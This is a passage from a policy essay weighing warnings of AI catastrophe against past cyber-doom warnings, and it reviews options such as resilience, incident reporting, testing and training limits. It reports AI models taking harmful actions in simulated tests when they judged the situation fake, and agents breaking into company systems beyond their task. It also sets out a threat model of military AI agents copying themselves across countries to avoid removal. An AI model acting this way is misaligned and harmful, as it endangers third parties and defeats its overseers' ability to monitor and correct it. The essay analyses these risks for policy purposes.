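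METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extension of the trend puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Treating that date as a forecast would be a mistake, but anyone who expects loss of control to happen slowly enough for people to correct each problem as it arises now needs to give reasons for expecting that.

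AI can progress quickly without current systems being catastrophically dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR disagreed about the warning signs, and thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

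### The critics' case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest skeptical account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because new methods have to be turned into usable products and organizations then have to change how they work. They think adoption will be slowest in areas such as medicine and infrastructure, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators are strict.

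They also distinguish capability from power. A brilliant system may still be able to do very little, because people decide what it can access. In their view, people don't need to outthink a superintelligence to control it. Engineers already limit dangerous systems with restricted permissions, monitoring, automatic cutoffs and outside audits, and can do the same with AI.

They answer the King Midas problem by arguing that a system that understood instructions so crudely would fail long before anyone gave it real power. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them or broke traffic laws on the way, its owner would take it out of service. A company would have to ignore many small failures before it put the same system in charge of anything important. They regard systems behaving well only during tests as an engineering problem that developers can find and correct.

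The events of 2026 support part of this argument, since failures did appear first where little was at stake, and companies responded to them. Anthropic closed off its tests from the internet, added monitors and began testing for the behavior it had missed. Its newer models also did better in a recreation of the Mythos 5 case. Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31 percent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5. In all of the harmful runs, the models' reasoning treated something about the situation as fake. Because it was a simulation, nobody knows how well these rates predict behavior outside one.

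However, events in 2026 also exposed two weaknesses in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Restricted permissions work only if someone sets them up correctly, and Anthropic and its partner wrongly believed that the models had no internet access. Slow adoption protects an organization only against AI that it chooses to use. The companies that Claude broke into had not decided to trust it with anything, so their own caution about AI would have made no difference. The argument is strongest for an AI that runs a hospital or a power station, and considerably weaker for an agent that can reach either over the internet.

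El Louadi names three preconditions for catastrophe that had not appeared by November 2025: an intelligence explosion, strategic awareness, and deadly misalignment that nobody can correct. By a strict standard, all three are still absent. People still direct AI research at Anthropic, and the company found no sign that the AI in the break-ins had goals beyond its task.

His supporting evidence has held up less well. He argued that progress was smooth and came simply from companies using more computing power, but METR found an acceleration that computing power doesn't explain. He also argued that returns were diminishing, because annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending grew nearly fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, regardless of how fast their abilities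 are improving.

He also claimed that the rate of catastrophic failures was falling by orders of magnitude every year. Biased reasoning has become less common in Anthropic's newer models. But in the recreated hacking test, Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21 percent of runs, and the three later models mentioned above all did so more often. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, but they don't suggest that catastrophic failures are becoming ten times rarer each year.

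Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the complaint that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that faster development then made more people worried. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but their explanation is plausible.

The critics have a good case against the claim that catastrophe is close to certain, and against treating the 2026 incidents as a small version of it. Their case for ruling catastrophe out is weaker, because it mostly relies on people noticing failures in time, and in most of Anthropic's cases people noticed weeks or months later.

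### When a state loses control of its own agent

Misuse and loss of control could also combine. Former NSA head Paul Nakasone told Axios that a government that had broken into another country's food or water systems might accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent there. Breaking in is much of the hard work, and a military agent may start inside a water plant, whereas an agent that escapes from a company's test has to find its own way in.

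Fear of retaliation would be less useful against a loss of control than against a deliberate attack. It gives a government a strong reason not to order an outage, but it may not stop it from keeping access to the target's systems for a future war. If its hackers use AI agents to maintain that access at hundreds of sites, an error by the agents could cause an outage that the government had decided against.

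Dubber and Lazar develop a more extreme version. They define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous system that plans and carries out hacking operations. They argue that states will want such systems, partly to threaten an enemy's infrastructure and partly as a "dead hand" that could retaliate even after an attack had destroyed the government. This could appeal especially to small countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Competition might then push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly.

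A military drone that escapes control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, which limits the damage. Dubber and Lazar's main point is that software has no such limit. An agent could copy itself to computers in many countries and divide its parts among them, so that it kept working when defenders removed some. Defenders could never be certain they had found every copy. The agent might spread this way because its makers designed it to survive, or because surviving helped it complete its mission, as the argument from instrumental convergence predicts.

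When they wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought AI could already do most stages of an attack separately, and was weakest at deciding what to do inside the target. That gap looks smaller after the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, in which agents completed long break-ins without human direction. But those agents were looking for information and did not need to operate a power plant.

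Skeptics might object that autonomous systems are too fragile to work for long against an enemy who is trying to confuse them. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can operate more easily on computer networks than on a battlefield because networks follow clear rules, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage without any intelligence. This is a good answer about whether such software could spread, but it doesn't show that the software could destroy infrastructure. Those worms ruined office computers, and there is no recorded case of software spreading by itself and wrecking power equipment in many places.

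Another objection is that an AI model is too large to copy itself unnoticed. Dubber and Lazar point out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies before anyone detected them. But unlike a stolen file, a working model needs powerful chips that somebody owns and pays to run. Dubber and Lazar accept that an agent scattered across distant machines would be slower and easier to notice, and they expect engineers to reduce these problems within a few years. Until then, an agent would have to choose between staying hidden and reasoning well, much as Maschmeyer's hackers must choose between speed and control.

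The greatest danger of an accident of this kind might be that people decide to retaliate for an outage that no person chose to cause. Officials in the victim's government would see an outage at a plant that a foreign power had hacked, and they would have little reason to believe it was a mistake. Chris Inglis, the first American national cyber director, worried in his interview with Axios about AI systems that both carry out attacks and detect them. People who receive reports from such systems may trust them enough to order a response.

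## What the warnings did to policy and what AI rules can take from that

Leon Panetta's 2012 speech was partly an appeal to Congress, and it failed. The Obama administration wanted a law to improve security at the companies that run critical infrastructure. Republicans led by Senator John McCain had blocked the bill that August, arguing that it would strain companies' finances, according to Utility Dive. It got 52 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed, even though its sponsors had already made the security standards voluntary. In October, Panetta warned that cyberattacks could derail trains and poison water, but when the Senate voted again in November, the bill got 51 votes.

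Officials then settled for weaker measures. President Obama ordered them to write voluntary standards in February 2013, and in 2015 Congress protected companies from lawsuits over sharing information about threats. A draft AI bill from June 2026 would extend the 2015 law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Sean Lawson writes that frightening scenarios seem to have influenced policy, since the White House appointed a "cybersecurity czar", the military created Cyber Command and Congress considered several bills. But Cyber Command followed a real breach of the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008, so the scenarios probably deserve only part of the credit.

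Binding rules mostly came after real incidents. American electricity companies have to meet security standards because Congress made reliability rules compulsory after the 2003 blackout, which hackers didn't cause. Within weeks of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, pipeline companies had to start reporting cyberattacks. In 2022 Congress ordered companies in critical sectors to report serious attacks within 72 hours, but CISA still hadn't finished working out the details at the end of 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to check the cybersecurity of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water industry groups sued.

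Lawmakers therefore seem to have responded more to moderate disasters that happened than to the enormous one that officials warned of. The AI executives rehearsing the "day after" a catastrophe have apparently drawn the same conclusion. The warnings may still have helped, because people had bills and standards ready when the incidents came.

### The United Nations norm of 2015

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. Under one of them, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks its legal obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. That December, the General Assembly called on all countries to follow the norms. Russian hackers caused the first Ukrainian blackout the same month.

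The norm assumes that a government chooses its attacks and can hold back. It also assumes that other governments can tell who broke it, since it has no inspectors or penalties. It doesn't cover criminals unless a state knowingly supports them. It is also hard to apply to prepositioning, as in the Volt Typhoon case, because hidden access hasn't damaged anything yet.

The word "intentionally" makes the norm a poor model for rules on loss of control. If a military AI agent shut down a foreign water plant by mistake, the government that deployed it could truthfully say it had intended no damage. A government can't promise that a system it no longer controls will do no damage, but it can promise not to put autonomous agents inside another country's water plants in the first place.

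### The "cyber Maginot Line"

James Lewis argued that by concentrating its cyber defense on infrastructure, the United States had created "a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around", as C4ISRNET quotes him. The Maginot Line was a chain of forts that France built along its border with Germany in the 1930s, and in 1940 the German army went around most of it through Belgium.

He had the 2016 presidential election in mind. Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and the emails came out before the election. A Russian company also ran fake American accounts on social media. None of this involved a power plant or a pipeline, and the government didn't add election systems to its official list of critical infrastructure until January 2017.

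Lewis's comparison is unfair in one way. Germany avoided the French forts because they were strong, but Russia had no such reason to avoid American infrastructure, because the United States never finished building its defenses. Congress had rejected the main bill to protect infrastructure, and many water companies had almost no defenses.

Officials also had some warning of the theft. An FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee in September 2015 to say hackers were in its network, but the technician who answered wasn't sure the agent was genuine, and months passed before anyone acted. This looks more like poor follow-up than a government focused on the wrong threat. Clapper had told Congress that "Cyber Armageddon" was not the main danger.

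A narrower version of the charge is more convincing. For 25 years officials had taught people that a serious cyberattack would break things, so stolen emails looked like ordinary spying until someone published them. This is hard to prove, because nobody knows what officials would have done without the warnings. It also relies partly on hindsight, since if the country had guarded its email and ignored the power grid, critics would now be citing Volt Typhoon as the threat everyone missed.

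### Whether fear makes people act

Lawson and Middleton think politicians who use fear tend to assume that if a little is good, more must be better. Psychologists have tested frightening messages, mostly about health, and have generally found that they work best when they include something useful people can do. A cyber warning can include an instruction to install a patch, but a warning that an unnamed nation could paralyze the country gives the ordinary listener, at least, nothing useful to do.

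Lawson also argues that doom scenarios encourage frightened governments to centralize control and put the military in charge. He would prefer systems that recover quickly and people who can organize their own repairs. The Ukrainian crews who closed breakers by hand support his point about recovery. His case for decentralization is weaker, because a small water company left to itself may never change its default passwords.

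In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that warnings that AI could cause human extinction have not led to sustained public action, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health.

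The advice may be good for campaigners, but a harm that worries the public more isn't necessarily more likely or more serious. The advice was also about the public, and governments can respond differently. A year later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for an international agreement because AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

### Does talk of AI catastrophe distract people?

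Critics say AI warnings misdirect attention in the same way. *Big bang, low bar* discusses at length a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The harms such critics have in mind include biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. There were 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI destroying humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those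 outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe.

One result pointed the other way, with people in the second study who read about extinction rating the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance after the researchers corrected for the many tests they had run. The third study, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, though a small one could exist.

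The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Lewis's complaint was about what governments defend, and a minister with one bill to pass and a fixed budget, unlike a survey respondent, has to leave things out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result therefore leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

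How much governments neglect other harms while guarding against AI catastrophe depends partly on which policies they choose. Requiring developers to report dangerous behavior can also expose fraud and privacy failures. An agreement that covers only superintelligence does nothing about a biased hiring program.

### Policies for people who disagree about the risk

People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still agree on some policies. A policy is worth adopting if pB + G is greater than C, where p is the chance that the warning is right, B is what the policy would save only if the warning is right, G is what it would save either way, and C is its cost.

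Suppose better backups cost $10 billion and prevent $12 billion in losses from ordinary outages and ransomware attacks. They are worth buying even if the chance of a catastrophe is zero. Now suppose a ban on training large AI models costs $1 trillion, has an even chance of preventing a $100 trillion disaster and has no other benefit. It is worth adopting only if the chance of that disaster without a ban is above 2 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the first policy needs much less agreement about the danger.

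#### Resilience and recovery

Backups, manual controls, spare transformers and staff who can work without computers help after a storm or a faulty update as well as after an attack. In June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to invest in making society more resilient, so that a biological or cyber attack would be harder to carry out. The Federation of American Scientists suggests writing plans for AI-enabled cyber crises and adding AI agents to official exercises. Britain's latest budget put £500 million into AI-powered cyber defenses, testing of advanced AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and local councils.

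Resilience is the best answer to the misuse claim, because quick repairs have limited nearly every large cyberattack so far. It is a much weaker answer to the loss-of-control claim, because repairs may not last while the AI agent remains in the network.

#### Incident reporting

Reports of small failures would help estimate the risk on either view. If companies don't disclose incidents, people arguing about AI will have to guess how many there are, as officials once did with break-ins to Pentagon computers. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

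The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that this duty depends heavily on one definition whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The law may not have required either report, which is a good reason to clarify it. Even under a clear law, developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and they found several of the 2026 break-ins only weeks or months later.

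In September 2026 the United States and China also announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

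The United States and Russia set up a similar channel for cyber incidents in 2013. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about election interference, but by then most of the damage was done. This suggests that a channel can't stop a government that intends harm, but one could be very useful when neither side does. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally shut down an American water plant, Beijing could explain that before Washington retaliated, though Washington would still have to believe the explanation.

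The United Nations has set up a slower way to share evidence. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to summarize research on AI's risks and benefits once a year, without recommending policies. This costs little and could give governments a common starting point. But an annual summary may be badly out of date by the time ministers read it if METR is right that progress at one leading company has roughly doubled in speed.

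#### Outside testing

In an earlier essay, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which American regulators test before airlines can use them. Testing AI models has some value even if catastrophe is very unlikely, because outsiders may find ordinary faults that a company missed or preferred to ignore.

The value of testing a model before release depends on what the testers can do with a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore provide little protection. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 meeting worried that it was already short of staff.

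Even better testers would be limited by the science, because nobody yet knows as much about what makes an AI agent disobey as an aircraft inspector knows about what makes a wing fail. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

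Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" combines testing and reporting. He wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to agree on four principles set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

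Governments could write the middle two into law fairly easily. The first is a goal that nobody knows how to guarantee, and the last is closer to a hope. Unless the standards that the AI Security Institute plans to publish are much more precise, the compact could end up like the 2015 norm, with wide support and no way to tell whether anyone is keeping to it.

#### Thresholds that trigger action

A good threshold specifies in advance a measurable event, a deadline and the response that will automatically follow the event. For example, a law could require a 90-day halt to new training at any company whose agents, acting against instructions, caused $1 billion of damage before the end of 2028. Skeptics should see little burden in such a rule, since they don't expect anyone to trigger it. If nothing has happened by the deadline, the rule's supporters have to make their case again.

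*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development in general. Under the speed limit, a company that finished training a model more capable than existing ones would have to wait before using it to help improve the next one.

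He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He says the period may grow. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then, but this is a weak threshold because Anthropic decides what "satisfied" means.

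Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. His optimistic case assumes that AI is six generations of Claude away from the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

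Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that Amodei gives no argument for his belief that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Even a few extra weeks of security work may be valuable if Amodei is right, but they mostly postpone the problem if nobody knows how to control a much more capable system.

#### Limits agreed between states

Amodei rejects a full pause as impossible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that could last decades. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

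Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total and requires official approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would have banned a run as large as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone who owns more than 16 top-end AI chips, 16 of which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

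This plan relies less on trust than the 2015 norm does. A government can hide a team of hackers in an office, but training advanced AI takes thousands of specialized chips that come from a few suppliers and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count those chips. Better methods could let developers train more dangerous models with less computation, so the draft also bans some research, but that ban is much harder to check.

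Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets and authoritarian governments might abuse the new powers. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. Theirs is the only one of these policies meant to prevent superintelligence from being built at all, but it would also do by far the most harm if the warnings about superintelligence are wrong.

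| Policy | If the warnings are right | If they are wrong | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience and recovery | Limits the damage from attacks | Still helps after storms, faulty updates and ransomware | Does little about a system that nobody can remove |
| Incident reporting | Reveals near misses early | Costs some paperwork and provides evidence of safety | Developers miss some incidents |
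| Outside testing | May catch a dangerous model before release | Still finds ordinary faults | Testers may lack staff, power or reliable methods |
| Thresholds | Slow development when the evidence gets worse | Cost little if nobody triggers them | Companies can set vague or very mild ones |
| Limits between states | Could prevent the most dangerous systems | Give up the benefits of AI for years or decades | Need inspections and political will |

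### Waiting for the first disaster

Governments have usually improved cybersecurity after something went wrong, and the damage was limited enough for that to work. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, which spread much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. Within weeks, the Pentagon funded the first computer emergency response team. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting cited the worm as an early case of people losing control of software, but the internet recovered in days.

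Waiting for the first disaster before acting works if that disaster is small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. Most AI misuse will probably meet both conditions. Loss of control might not, if the first serious failure involves a system that people can't remove. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of a serious loss of control, and that one in 50 such disasters would be impossible to recover from. A government that waits for the first one accepts a 0.1 percent chance of permanent catastrophe each year. Nobody knows the real figures, but a cautious government would not need the share of unrecoverable disasters to be high before it acted.

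Acting on a false alarm also leads to deaths if AI would have helped prevent them. Suppose a 90-day delay postpones medical advances that would save a million people a year. About 250,000 more people would die. Counting only people alive today, the delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 33,000 to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. On the same assumption, a 20-year halt would lead to 20 million deaths and would have to reduce the chance by about 1 in 400.

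These thresholds are low enough that almost any frightening story could seem to justify a delay, but the same arithmetic can also support the opposite policy. If Amodei is right that a pause would let a reckless government build dangerous AI first, pausing could raise the risk of extinction by as much as supporters of a pause hope to lower it. A very large possible loss is a reason to examine the evidence closely, but it doesn't by itself show which policy makes that loss less likely.
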